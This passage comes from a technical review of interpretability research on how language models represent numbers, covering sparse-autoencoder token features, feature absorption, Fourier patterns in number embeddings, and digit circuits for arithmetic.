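The 46-fold figure is based on very few features. Cho and colleagues give a prevalence of 0.14% for Gemma 2 9B, again relative to the size of one layer. With 16,384 features in a layer, that is about 23 features in the whole model. A prevalence 46 times lower in Llama's layers of 32,768 features corresponds to a single feature. They also explain that a conversion step in Llama Scope changed its activation values, so the first detection method finds almost nothing there.

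The second method finds 3,759 features in Gemma 2 9B (0.55% of the total) and 2,872 in Llama 3.1 8B (0.27%), which shrinks the difference in percentages to about twofold. This method doesn't measure prevalence well either, because it selects only from the top 1% of each layer. But it shows that most of the 46-fold difference depends on the detection method.

### What happens when researchers delete token features

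Cho and colleagues also tested whether the models use these features. Wherever a feature was active, they subtracted its contribution from the residual stream, ran the rest of the model, and measured the change in the score for the feature's own token as the next output. For the "triangle" feature, this is the score for outputting "triangle" again. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, subtracting single-token features lowered this score significantly more than subtracting other features of similar strength.

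Cho and colleagues used the second detection method here, which picks features whose directions resemble a token's embedding. Subtracting such a direction might lower that token's score whatever the model uses the feature for. To control for this, they compared single-token features with the most similarly aligned features they could find, and the difference remained significant in eight of nine tests. Close matches were scarce, though, especially in Llama.

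Among the five largest categories, number and digit features had the biggest effect. Deleting one lowered the score by an average of 0.52, compared with 0.22 for function words and 0.06 for ordinary nouns. This supports treating number-token detectors as working parts of the model, but the test shows only that the models use them to predict the same token again, not whether they also contribute to arithmetic or to reasoning about dates.

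The results also depended on the SAE family. Deleting a feature left the token's rank within twice its previous value for 96% to 98% of features in Llama Scope, compared with 62% to 71% in Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. Other features in Llama Scope apparently carry much of the same information. So if deleting a "1990s" feature has no effect, the model may still represent the decade through other features of the same SAE.

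### When a token feature takes over part of a concept

Feature absorption blurs the distinction between features that track a token and features that track something more general, and any count of token features relies on that distinction. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered it in *A is for Absorption* while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letters of words. One feature in layer 3 seemed to track "starts with S" and was active on most words beginning with that letter. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could still spell the word, and a different feature that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

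This happens because SAEs are trained to reconstruct the model's vectors with few active features. Suppose the vector for "short" is the sum *s* + *w*, where *s* stands for "starts with S" and *w* for the word itself. An SAE could reconstruct it with two active features, one for *s* and one for *w*. It could also learn a single feature with the direction *s* + *w* and leave the general "starts with S" feature inactive on this word. The second option gives the same reconstruction with one fewer active feature, so training favors it.

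Chanin and colleagues deleted the "short" feature to confirm that it had taken over the letter information. Deleting it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, deleting what remained no longer had a significant effect. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries.

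"A Is for Absorption" studied spelling rather than numbers, but the same conditions can arise with years. Any mention of 1999 is also a mention of a year in the 1990s, so a GPT-2 dictionary could learn a "1999" feature that includes the direction for the decade, while the general "1990s" feature stays inactive on that year. A researcher who tested only 1999 might then wrongly conclude that the model has no feature for the decade. Someone counting token detectors would count the "1999" feature as one, although it also carries information about the decade.

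### Why a high label score is weak evidence

Researchers usually have a language model label features, because dictionaries contain too many to label by hand. They then test whether each label predicts where its feature is active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether a high score on this test shows that the model has learned something. They trained SAEs on open research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters.

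A random transformer has learned nothing about years or quantities, but the labels for its features often scored about as well as those for the trained model. The scores differed more in the smallest models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding. Label scores then fell to near chance, so the earlier scores depended on each token having a consistent vector.

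To see what the features responded to, they measured how widely each feature's activity spread over different tokens:

*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …)

Here *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of the feature's total activity that fall on each token. A feature active only on 33 has an *H* of 0, and one equally active on the ten GPT-2 tokens for 1990 to 1999 has an *H* of 3.3. *H* rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random models, which suggests that the random models' features remained tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models, but average label scores cannot show that they have.

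Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. In one version, training could move feature directions only slightly from their random starting points. Labels for its features still predicted their activity with 88% accuracy, compared with 90% for a normal SAE. The partly random SAEs also produced features with labels such as "terms related to measurements and quantities" and "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines". A plausible label about quantities or time is therefore poor evidence that training the SAE has found a special direction for them.

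The way they score labels also helps to explain how a label as broad as "sequences of numerical values" can survive. The scoring model sees 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 random ones that don't, and predicts which are which. For feature 7689, every activating passage would contain a number, so the broad label would get all 50 right. It would go wrong only on the random passages that contain some other number. If *q* is the share of random passages with a number in them, the accuracy is

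(1 + (1 − *q*))/2 = 1 − *q*/2

If one random passage in five contains a number, the broad label scores 90%, even though the feature is inactive on nearly all numbers. Comparing the feature's activation on 33 with its activation on 47 or 82 would reveal the error.

Automatic labels can also fail to name the token that activates a feature. Cho and colleagues found that only 64% of the Neuronpedia labels for the 364 single-token features in GPT-2 contained the word that activated the feature most. Some of the other labels may be correct paraphrases. In Gemma 2 2B, however, a feature for the token "al" was labeled "the word et", presumably because "al" often follows "et" in citations.

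### No rate for numbers and dates

None of these studies reports what share of features labeled as numbers or dates are token detectors. The nearest figure comes from Cho and colleagues, who sorted 26,594 single-token features by type and found that 176 of them (0.7%) were for numbers or digits. That is the share of token detectors that involve numbers. To calculate the share of number features that are token detectors, one would also need the total number of features with number labels. The 176 would be 88% of that total if it were 200, but less than 9% if it were 2,000.

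The general rates can't substitute for rates measured on number features, because number tokens are unlike word tokens. A typical noun has one token that nearly always carries its meaning, so "triangle" may be an accurate label for a feature that detects that token. Gemma 2 has only ten number tokens and Llama 3 only 1,110, so each one appears in many unrelated numbers. "The 1990s" is the wrong label for a feature that detects the token 199, because that token also appears in prices and quantities.

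The rate of token detectors might be higher or lower among number features than among the reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested. Measuring it requires a sample of number features.

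## Do periodic patterns in number embeddings show that a model understands numbers?

SAE studies examine number tokens one feature at a time. Other researchers have compared the embeddings of all number tokens at once and found waves in them that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These periods fit the decimal system so well that many people took them as evidence that language models learn how numbers are structured.

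Periodic patterns alone are weak evidence that a model understands numbers, because Fu and colleagues also found them in simple counts of number tokens. More informative tests are whether a probe can read a number's last digit from its embedding and whether changing the patterns changes the model's answers.

### How researchers found the waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2 XL. They put the embeddings of its tokens for 0 to 520 in numerical order and applied a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series repeats at each interval. For *N* numbers with embeddings *e*(0), *e*(1) and so on, the transform at period *T* is

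*F*(*T*) = (1/√*N*) × [*e*(0)*w*(0) + *e*(1)*w*(1) + … + *e*(*N* − 1)*w*(*N* − 1)]

Here *w*(*n*) = exp(−2π*in*/*T*) is a wave that completes one cycle every *T* numbers. The terms add up if the embeddings rise and fall in step with the wave, and mostly cancel if they don't. The power is the squared length of *F*(*T*), and a Fourier spike is a period whose power is clearly higher than that of neighbouring periods. GPT-2 XL had spikes at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

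A spike at period 10 means that the average embedding of numbers depends on their last digit. Fu and colleagues proved an exact version of this. The total power at period 10 and at the periods that fit a whole number of times into 10 equals *N* times the variance among the ten average embeddings, one for each last digit. This total includes the spike at period 2.5, because 2.5 fits into 10 four times.

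Zhou and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 XL uses waves when it adds. After extra training on sums of numbers up to 260, the model got 99.7% of new problems right. Removing the fast waves (those with short periods) from the outputs of its layers cut accuracy to 27%, and removing the slow ones cut it to 6%. When the slow waves were removed from one type of layer, the model often missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. When the fast waves were removed from the other type, it missed by less than 6. The slow waves seem to give the rough size of the answer and the fast ones its last digit.

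A small GPT-2 trained only on addition reached 54% accuracy, but it reached 100% when it started with the embeddings of a model trained on ordinary text. Those embeddings contain more than periodic patterns, so this experiment doesn't show that the patterns caused the improvement.

### From waves to a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed a formula for the vector at a number's token. In GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they modeled the vector for a number *a* as a weighted combination of *a* itself and the pairs

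cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair traces a circle as *a* increases, and the straight-line term stretches the circle into a helix. Circles are convenient for addition because adding numbers corresponds to adding rotations. At period 10, the number 7 is seven tenths of a turn. Adding 8 contributes another eight tenths, for a total of one and a half turns, which is the same position as 5, the last digit of 15.

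To test the formula, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the vector at that number with the one the helix formula predicts for the right number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real vector and 3.1 for a polynomial formula of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. This is much stronger evidence than a spike because it tests whether the model uses the pattern.

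Even in these models, the helix doesn't fully describe how numbers are represented. For integer division and multiplication by 1.5, a general-purpose summary of the vectors with the same number of components worked better than the helix. In GPT-J, the main direction of variation also has a sharp break at 100, where the token count doesn't change. Cacioli found a similar jump in Llama 3.

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only numbers that are each a single token for the models. They point out that Gemma 2 must take extra steps to combine its single-digit tokens.

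### The same spikes without a model

Fu and colleagues counted how often each of Llama 3's tokens for 0 to 999 occurs in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and applied the same transform to the counts. The result also had spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10, probably because people favour round numbers. If 40, 50 and 60 are more common than their neighbours, the counts rise every ten numbers.

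Embeddings can reflect how often tokens appear in the text. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that frequent tokens have shorter embedding vectors than rare ones. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) reports that the arrangement of the embeddings also comes to reflect the tokens' frequency ranks during training. If round numbers have shorter vectors, length alone would produce a spike at period 10.

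Fu and colleagues tested this by training a model with 300 million parameters on altered text. They replaced every number token with a random one, drawn according to how common each token is. The model could learn only each number token's frequency from this text, yet its embeddings had nearly the same spikes as those of a model trained on the original text.

Properties of text other than frequency can also create such patterns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proved that simple word embeddings become wave-shaped when how often two words occur together depends only on the distance between them, as it roughly does for months and years. *Context Staircase* (2026) found that weekdays form a circle in counts of which token comes next.

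### Does the tokenizer shape the counts?

Fu and colleagues counted tokens without separating whole numbers from pieces of longer ones, so each mention of 2024 adds to the counts for 202 and 4.

Some of these pieces would strengthen the spike at period 10. Llama 3 splits 1200, 1500 and 2500 into 120, 150 and 250, each followed by 0, which adds to the counts of tokens ending in 0. Years instead inflate the counts of all the tokens from about 190 to 202, which makes one broad bump rather than a repeating pattern. The spikes in the counts could therefore come partly from the tokenizer.

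Tokenization probably doesn't explain all of the periodic patterns in number embeddings. GloVe, an older method that gives each whole word its own vector, produces the same spikes in its number embeddings. Counting only whole numbers of up to three digits, and excluding pieces of longer numbers, would show how much those pieces contribute.

### Why a spike does not guarantee a readable digit

Even when the averages for different last digits differ, the individual numbers may overlap so much that a probe can't tell them apart. A small example with even and odd numbers shows how. Suppose each embedding is a single value instead of a long vector, and compare two ways of encoding the numbers from 0 to 9:

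| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Code B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 15 | 16 | 19 |

At period 2, the wave *w* alternates between 1 and −1, so the power is the squared difference between the sum for even numbers and the sum for odd numbers, divided by 10. For code A this is (5 − 20)²/10 = 22.5, and for code B it is (40 − 55)²/10 = 22.5. The spikes are the same size, and in both codes the values for odd numbers average 3 higher than those for even numbers.

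In code A, all the even numbers lie below 2.5 and all the odd numbers lie above it, so a probe with a single cutoff can separate them perfectly. In code B, even and odd numbers alternate along the line. No single cutoff classifies more than six of the ten numbers correctly, and if we extend code B to a thousand numbers, the best possible accuracy is 50.1%.

Fu and colleagues proved that for any period *T* and any amount of power at that period, there are embeddings from which a linear probe can barely beat chance at reading *n* mod *T*, the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*. Conversely, if there is no power at *T* or at any period that fits evenly into it, the average embedding is the same for every remainder, and a standard linear probe stays at chance. A spike is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to read the remainder.

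Real embeddings have a thousand or more dimensions, so a probe can look for a direction along which the groups separate cleanly. The spectrum cannot show whether such a direction exists, because it sums power over all dimensions.

### Which models pass the stricter test?

Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network on the same ten billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, all with Llama 3's tokenizer. They then fitted linear probes to the number embeddings and scored them on held-out numbers with Cohen's κ, which corrects for guessing:

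κ = 100 × (accuracy − 1/*T*)/(1 − 1/*T*)

A κ of 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit (*T* = 10), the Transformer reached 85, so the probe got about 87% of last digits right. The raw token counts stayed at chance, and so did an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. Yet the LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer.

Next, they trained the same Transformer on altered versions of the text:

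| Change to the training text or to what the model could see | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight number tokens visible together | 77.2 |
| Context of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only one number token visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Context of two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled by frequency | chance |

The spikes remained after all of these changes, but how well the last digit could be read from the embeddings depended much more on the text. Swapping kept realistic sequences of numbers but broke their connection to the surrounding words, and κ fell from 85.4 to 28.8. The model therefore learns about last digits largely from how people use particular numbers, which it cannot learn from frequency alone.

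Eight large public models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, pass this test. The probes recover *n* mod 2, *n* mod 5 and *n* mod 10 almost perfectly. But the last digit determines all three, so these scores count as only one success. A model could also get them by learning that the token 347 is spelled with a final 7, without representing how large 347 is.

Remainders after division by 7 or 9 are a harder test, because they depend on every digit. Llama 3 8B scored 100 for mod 10, but only 10.5 for mod 9 and at chance for mod 7. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, scored 92.0 for mod 9 and 84.4 for mod 7, which it could not have reached from the last digit alone.

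### A token lookup in the test on longer numbers

Fu and colleagues also probed numbers up to 999,999, using the last token's vector from a middle layer. They consider this a harder test because the last token alone doesn't identify the number. In Llama 3 8B, κ was 99.1 for mod 10, 98.5 for mod 100 and 92.1 for mod 1000.

Llama 3's tokenizer makes the test easier than it looks. The last token of 482915 is 915, which is the number mod 1000. If we draw numbers evenly from 1,000 to 999,999, 90% have six digits, so their last token gives the answer. For mod 100, the last token is enough for every number with five or six digits, or 99% of the total. A probe that used only the last token would therefore score about as well as the probes did.

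These scores are poor evidence that the model combines the tokens, although it may well do so. GPT-2 scored 98.1 for mod 1000, and it splits numbers irregularly, so a simple lookup is less likely to succeed. To rule out the lookup in Llama 3, one could test only four-digit numbers, whose last token holds a single digit.

### How the tokenizer creates waves in addition

In another experiment, Fu and colleagues trained Transformers only on addition, so that ordinary text could not influence the embeddings. In one version, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens. In the other, every number and every sum was at most 999 and took one token.

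To see why this matters, take 400700 + 250600:

1. The tokenizer splits the numbers into 400, 700 and 250, 600.
2. The last tokens add up to 1,300, which doesn't fit into three digits. The model has to write 300 and carry 1.
3. The first tokens and the carry add up to 651, so the answer is 651, 300.

Every output token follows the rule

output = (first token + second token + carry) mod 1000

The last token of the answer must be 300 for both 100 + 200 and 700 + 600, so the numbers behave like positions on a circle of 1,000. Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000 evenly, waves with these periods fit around the circle and help the model find the right position. These models use the same table of vectors to read and write tokens, so the requirements for predicting the right token also shape the input embeddings.

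(The rule assumes that the groups line up from the right. With Llama 3's cuts from the left, that happens when the numbers have three, six or nine digits. If they all have four or five, the last token wraps at 10 or 100 instead, which favours the same periods.)

With single-token addition, no sum exceeds 999, so none wraps around. The problems would have the same answers on a circle of 1,111 positions or on a straight line.

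The results matched this account. With longer numbers, the embeddings developed spikes at the expected periods, and probes recovered *n* mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly under both training algorithms that Fu and colleagues tried. With single tokens, the spectrum varied with the algorithm and the random starting point, and probe accuracy stayed near chance.

Those two versions also differed in the range and number of problems, so Fu and colleagues compared two tokenizers on the same task, six-digit addition. The waves and readable remainders appeared with the tokenizer that split numbers into groups of three digits, but not with the one that kept most numbers whole. In models trained this way, the periodic code is part of how the model adds, but it appears only when the tokenizer splits the numbers.

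This also qualifies a conclusion from Zhou and colleagues. They trained GPT-2 XL on addition from scratch, found no periodic patterns, and concluded that training on ordinary text was crucial. But all their problems used single-token numbers. Training on addition with multi-token numbers might have produced the patterns without any ordinary text.

### Other number bases

Fu and colleagues repeated the six-digit experiment in base 15 and base 16 to test whether the periods come from the decimal system. In base 15, the probes recovered remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary periods and the probes did no better than chance.

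Wrapping around is therefore not enough to produce readable remainders. Every power of 16 is even, so by the argument about circles, a wave of period 2 should have helped in base 16 too. Fu and colleagues suggest that the base must also split into factors with no common divisor greater than 1. The problem "add mod 10" breaks into the independent problems "add mod 2" and "add mod 5", and 15 likewise splits into 3 and 5, but 16 has no such split. Three bases are too few to confirm this explanation.

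### Do all models share one code?

Štefánik and colleagues make the strongest case that the waves reflect something general. They compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families and found that the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in all eight. They chose 63 because it was the longest list on which the models agreed perfectly, so the close agreement matters more than the exact figure.

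One would also expect the embeddings to agree on frequencies if similar web text shaped them all through the same set of number tokens. At least one model is an exception to this agreement. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) found little of the wave pattern in OLMo 2 32B. The later comparison did not include this model because hardware limits ruled out models with more than 30 billion parameters.

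The probes provide better evidence. Štefánik and colleagues built one that computes a set of values *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on from the model's vector, then gives each candidate number *r* from 0 to 999 the score

*z*₁*a*₁ sin(*φ*₁ + *f*₁*r*) + *z*₂*a*₂ sin(*φ*₂ + *f*₂*r*) + …

Training determines the strength *a*, starting point *φ* and frequency *f* of each wave. Because the waves continue through numbers missing from the training data, the probe can identify those numbers too. In recipes, medical codes, legal dates and mathematics problems, it identified held-out numbers with over 90% accuracy in most tests, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

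Neither of the simpler explanations fits this result. Each number from 0 to 999 has its own token in these models, so the probe could not have identified a held-out number from a token it had trained on. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, frequency alone was not enough to read even the last digit. These embeddings must encode individual numbers in an orderly way.

The models also seem to use this code. Štefánik and colleagues pushed the vectors behind wrong answers towards the wave pattern for the right answer. With the best setting for each layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors.

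In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary text also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts transferred poorly to ordinary text. A result from prompts such as "12 + 35 =" may therefore be weak evidence about how the model represents numbers in a news article.

The 99% recovery of the preceding token in longer numbers, described earlier, is weaker evidence that models represent whole values, because a model that only kept a list of the tokens would pass the same test.

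### When every digit is a token

OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 all have a token for every number from 0 to 999, so the agreement between them covers only one kind of tokenization. A model with single-digit tokenization has no embedding for 347, so the original measurement can't be made on it. Waves could still appear in later layers, after attention has combined the digits.

In *Beyond the Readout* (2026), Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues looked for periodic patterns in Google's Gemma 4 12B, which reads numbers digit by digit. They used additions and subtractions with answers from 0 to 99 and examined the vectors just before the answer. From about layer 35 of 48, the vectors formed a circle ordered by the last digit of the result, so Gemma also appears to have a periodic code, judging by shape alone.

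Juan and colleagues tested whether this code controls the answer. They first found a small set of directions along which swapping two problems' vectors also swaps their answers, then swapped along only the 11 directions that best matched the waves. This produced about 84% of the full effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where the set had 16 directions, but only about 23% in Gemma, where it had 22. Gemma's other 11 directions produced about 7%, and the full effect appeared only when they swapped all 22 together.

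The tokenizer could explain part of this difference, because Gemma has to keep the second digit of its answer for a later step, while Llama writes both digits at once. But Gemma 4 is also newer, was trained differently, and processes images as well as text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of tokenization. It does show that a visible circle can contribute a lot to one model's answers and little to another's.

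## Do models compute with values or with digits, and does the tokenizer decide?

A model could represent 347 as a quantity between 300 and 400, or as the digits 3, 4 and 7. A small error in the quantity turns 347 into 346 or 350, while an error in one digit can turn it into 247 or 387. The tokenizer might determine which representation a model uses, because Gemma 2's tokenizer splits 347 into three digits while Llama 3's keeps it as a single token.

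With either kind of tokenizer, researchers can read both a number's digits and its approximate size from the model's vectors. The tokenizer has a clearer effect on addition, where it influences how many digits of the answer the model works out at once.

### Reading digits from a circle

In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva began with Llama 3 8B's addition errors. They gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers, and most of the wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors affected only one digit of the answer, often not the last one. They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger when the two differed in a single digit. A model that compares quantities should do best when the hundreds differ, but Llama was least accurate there, at 92%, compared with 97% for the tens and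 94% for the units.

To look inside the models, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B each number up to 2000 on its own and recorded the vector *h* at its last token. For each digit position they trained a circular probe, a matrix *P* that maps the vector to a point on a circle:

*P h* ≈ (cos(2π*t*/*b*), sin(2π*t*/*b*))

Here *t* is the digit and *b* is the number base. In base 10, the digit 7 is placed at seven tenths of a turn, or 252 degrees, and the angle of the predicted point determines which digit the probe predicts. Levy and Geva trained on 1,800 numbers, tested on the other 200, and counted a number as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives averages over all layers from the third onwards.

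| Base | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 72% |
| 9 | 7% | 8% |
| 10 | 91% | 92% |
| 11 | 8% | 12% |
| 2000 (the whole number as one digit) | under 1% | under 1% |

The last row is weaker evidence against values than it looks, because the base 2000 probe has to be much more precise than the base 10 probe. Neighbouring digits in base 10 are 36 degrees apart, so the probe can be off by up to 18 degrees, while in base 2000 the margin is less than a tenth of a degree. A vector that encoded every number to within 1% would still fail the base 2000 test most of the time. Bases 9 and 11 are fairer comparisons because their probes need about as much precision as the base 10 probe. Their low scores show that the code is specific to decimal digits.

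Llama 3's vectors must encode the digits of its number tokens systematically, because a probe that relied on a token lookup could not have scored 91%. About half of the numbers up to 2000 have two tokens, such as 123 and 4 for 1234, and nearly all of those tokens also appeared in other numbers in the training data. The numbers up to 999 have one token each, so the token of a held-out number was usually new to the probe. Even if the probe got every two-token number right, it had to get about 82% of the single-token numbers right to reach 91% overall. Levy and Geva also report that the probes generalize to numbers written as words, which the training data did not include. The score for Mistral is weaker evidence, because its last vector only has to hold copies of the digits before it.

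They then tested whether Llama uses this code. On prompts such as "375 + 0 =", they flipped the circle for one digit at layer 3, which should change that digit by 5, for example turning 375 into 325. The model produced exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Swapping in a random number token would succeed 0.1% of the time, and moving the vector along a straight "value" direction towards a chosen number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The digit code therefore affects the output, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that other copies of the number remain intact, or that some information has already moved elsewhere before layer 3.

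### Values with limited precision

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, make the main case that models compute with values. They gave Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits, with 1,000 problems for each length. A linear probe on the vector at a number's last digit predicted the logarithm of the number. The fit was very good at every layer, including the first.

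All three models read one digit per token, so the token count alone gives away a number's length. With nine equally common lengths, the base-10 logarithms have a variance of about 6.67 between lengths and 0.065 within a length. A probe that used only the length would therefore reach

R² = 1 − 0.065/(6.67 + 0.065) = 0.990

Zhu and colleagues used probes to predict the values of numbers from the activations of Llama 2 7B. At the first layer, numbers of the same length got about the same prediction, whatever their true values. By layer 10, the predictions followed the true values closely.

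Their control experiment shows that the vectors hold more than the number's length. They trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the numbers in the problem. These probes could also use length, but they did consistently worse than the probes for the real numbers.

However, the linear probe was imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half of its predictions came within 1% of the true number, although reading the first three digits correctly would always be enough to get that close. A small neural network did no better, so a simple nonlinearity in how the model encodes numbers is unlikely to explain the imprecision.

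When Zhu and colleagues intervened on the numbers that Mistral had read, the results pointed to digits. In one example, they took the problem 5678 + 1234 = 6912 and ran it again with 9999 as the first number. They then copied the vector at one digit of 9999 into the original problem at layer 8. At the third digit, a probe can read about 567 from the original vector and about 999 from the replacement. If Mistral had used these running values, the swap should have changed the number's first digits as well. Only the third digit changed:

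| Position of the copied vector | Mistral's answer | Matches the sum |
|---|---|---|
| First digit | 10912 | 9678 + 1234 |
| Second digit | 7212 | 5978 + 1234 |
| Third digit | 6932 | 5698 + 1234 |
| Fourth digit | 6913 | 5679 + 1234 |

The running value was readable, but Mistral did not appear to use it. Mistral's tokenizer may make it easier to compute without that value, since the model has a separate vector for each digit.

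In a second intervention, Zhu and colleagues targeted the answer by pushing the last vector of the prompt in the direction that the probe associated with larger results. Mistral gave a larger answer in 73% of 1,000 problems. For 2936 + 3519, the answer rose from 6455 to 12515. Any larger number counted as a success, so the experiment shows that the direction influences the size of the answer, but not that Mistral adds by moving along it.

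### One changed digit under two kinds of tokenizer

A model that represents values should react more strongly to a change in a number's first digit than in its fourth. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MOMATUNE* on lists of measurements from a particle physics dataset. They changed one digit of one measurement by 1 and measured how far the average vector for the whole list moved. Going from 0.4271 to 0.5271 changes the value a thousand times as much as going to 0.4272. Their score was the average movement after a first-digit edit divided by the average movement after a fourth-digit edit, so a model that ignored place value would score about 1.

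| Model | Tokenization | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Single digits | 2.14 |
| Qwen3 14B | Single digits | 2.04 |
| Mistral 7B | Single digits | 1.65 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Single digits | 1.12 |
| phi-4 | Groups of up to three | 1.94 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Groups of up to three | 1.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Groups of up to three | 1.51 |

The average is 1.74 for the single-digit models and 1.75 for the others, so the tokenizer made no visible difference. But the test could easily have missed one. It used only 200 lists per model, and in a separate run on Qwen2.5 1.5B the 95% confidence interval was 1.1 to 3.8, which covers nearly the whole range of values in the table. Averaging over every token in a list also dilutes the effect of changing one token.

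More training had a much larger effect. When Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B to predict the next token in lists like these, its ratio rose from 2.1 to 13.8 with the tokenizer unchanged. Single-digit tokens evidently don't prevent a model from giving the leading digits more weight.

### Separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds

These experiments mostly concern the numbers a model reads. To study how a model computes an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a set of components that together perform a task. They do much of this search in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers and contain thousands of simple units called neurons.

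Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for neurons that deal with only one digit position. They ran 1,000 additions of three-digit numbers, all without carries, and grouped them by the two digits in a given position. For the units, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 fall into the same group, because both require 7 + 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score for that position:

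*F* = (variance between the groups' average activations) / (variance within the groups)

The circuit for a position included each neuron whose score *F* exceeded a threshold. The digit pair explains a share *F*/(1 + *F*) of a neuron's variance. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the best thresholds were 0.6 for units, 0.5 for tens and 0.9 for hundreds, which correspond to shares of 38%, 33% and 47%. Many neurons in these circuits therefore vary mostly for reasons other than the digit pair.

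Baeumel and colleagues tested the circuits by swapping activations between problems. In one example, they ran 347 + 231 (= 578) but replaced the activations of the neurons in the units circuit with those from 261 + 512 (= 773). Llama output 573, which combines the 57 of the first answer with the 3 of the second. The next table shows how often such a swap changed the output to exactly the intended answer, over 200 pairs of problems.

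| Model and operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B, addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B, addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models have a single token for each of these numbers, so the tokenizer does not separate the digits. The swaps show that the models can still process one digit of the answer partly independently of the others.

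The separation is far from clean. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units circuit lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points. Of those, 31 went to the intended answer, 18 to other combinations of the two answers' digits, and 30 to outputs that no such combination could produce. The rates in the table are also somewhat optimistic, because they use the best threshold for each circuit.

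The three circuits are also large, together containing an average of 60.3% of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B. They share under 2% of their neurons at thresholds of 0.7 and above, but the best thresholds for units and tens were below 0.7.

Carries seem to need a separate mechanism. Baeumel and colleagues ran 347 + 231 with the units circuit's activations taken from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer shifted mainly towards 572, which has the new units digit but lacks the carry that would make it 582.

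The hundreds circuit may also have less to do with digits than its name suggests. If all carry-free additions are equally likely, the hundreds digits explain 98.5% of the variance in the answer. A neuron whose activation rises with the size of the answer would therefore have a Fisher score of about 64 for the hundreds, far above the threshold of 0.9, and would join the circuit even though it tracks value. Swapping a rough magnitude would also give the intended answer if the tens and units came from elsewhere. The same neuron would score only about 0.015 for the tens and even less for the units, so those two circuits are better evidence for digit-by-digit computation.

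### What happens in a model that writes single digits?

The abstract of *Modular Arithmetic*, by Baeumel and colleagues, states that digit circuits exist regardless of tokenization. But *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, which Baeumel and colleagues published a year later, cites the same study as showing that models with single-digit tokens develop only one such circuit, while the other models develop three.

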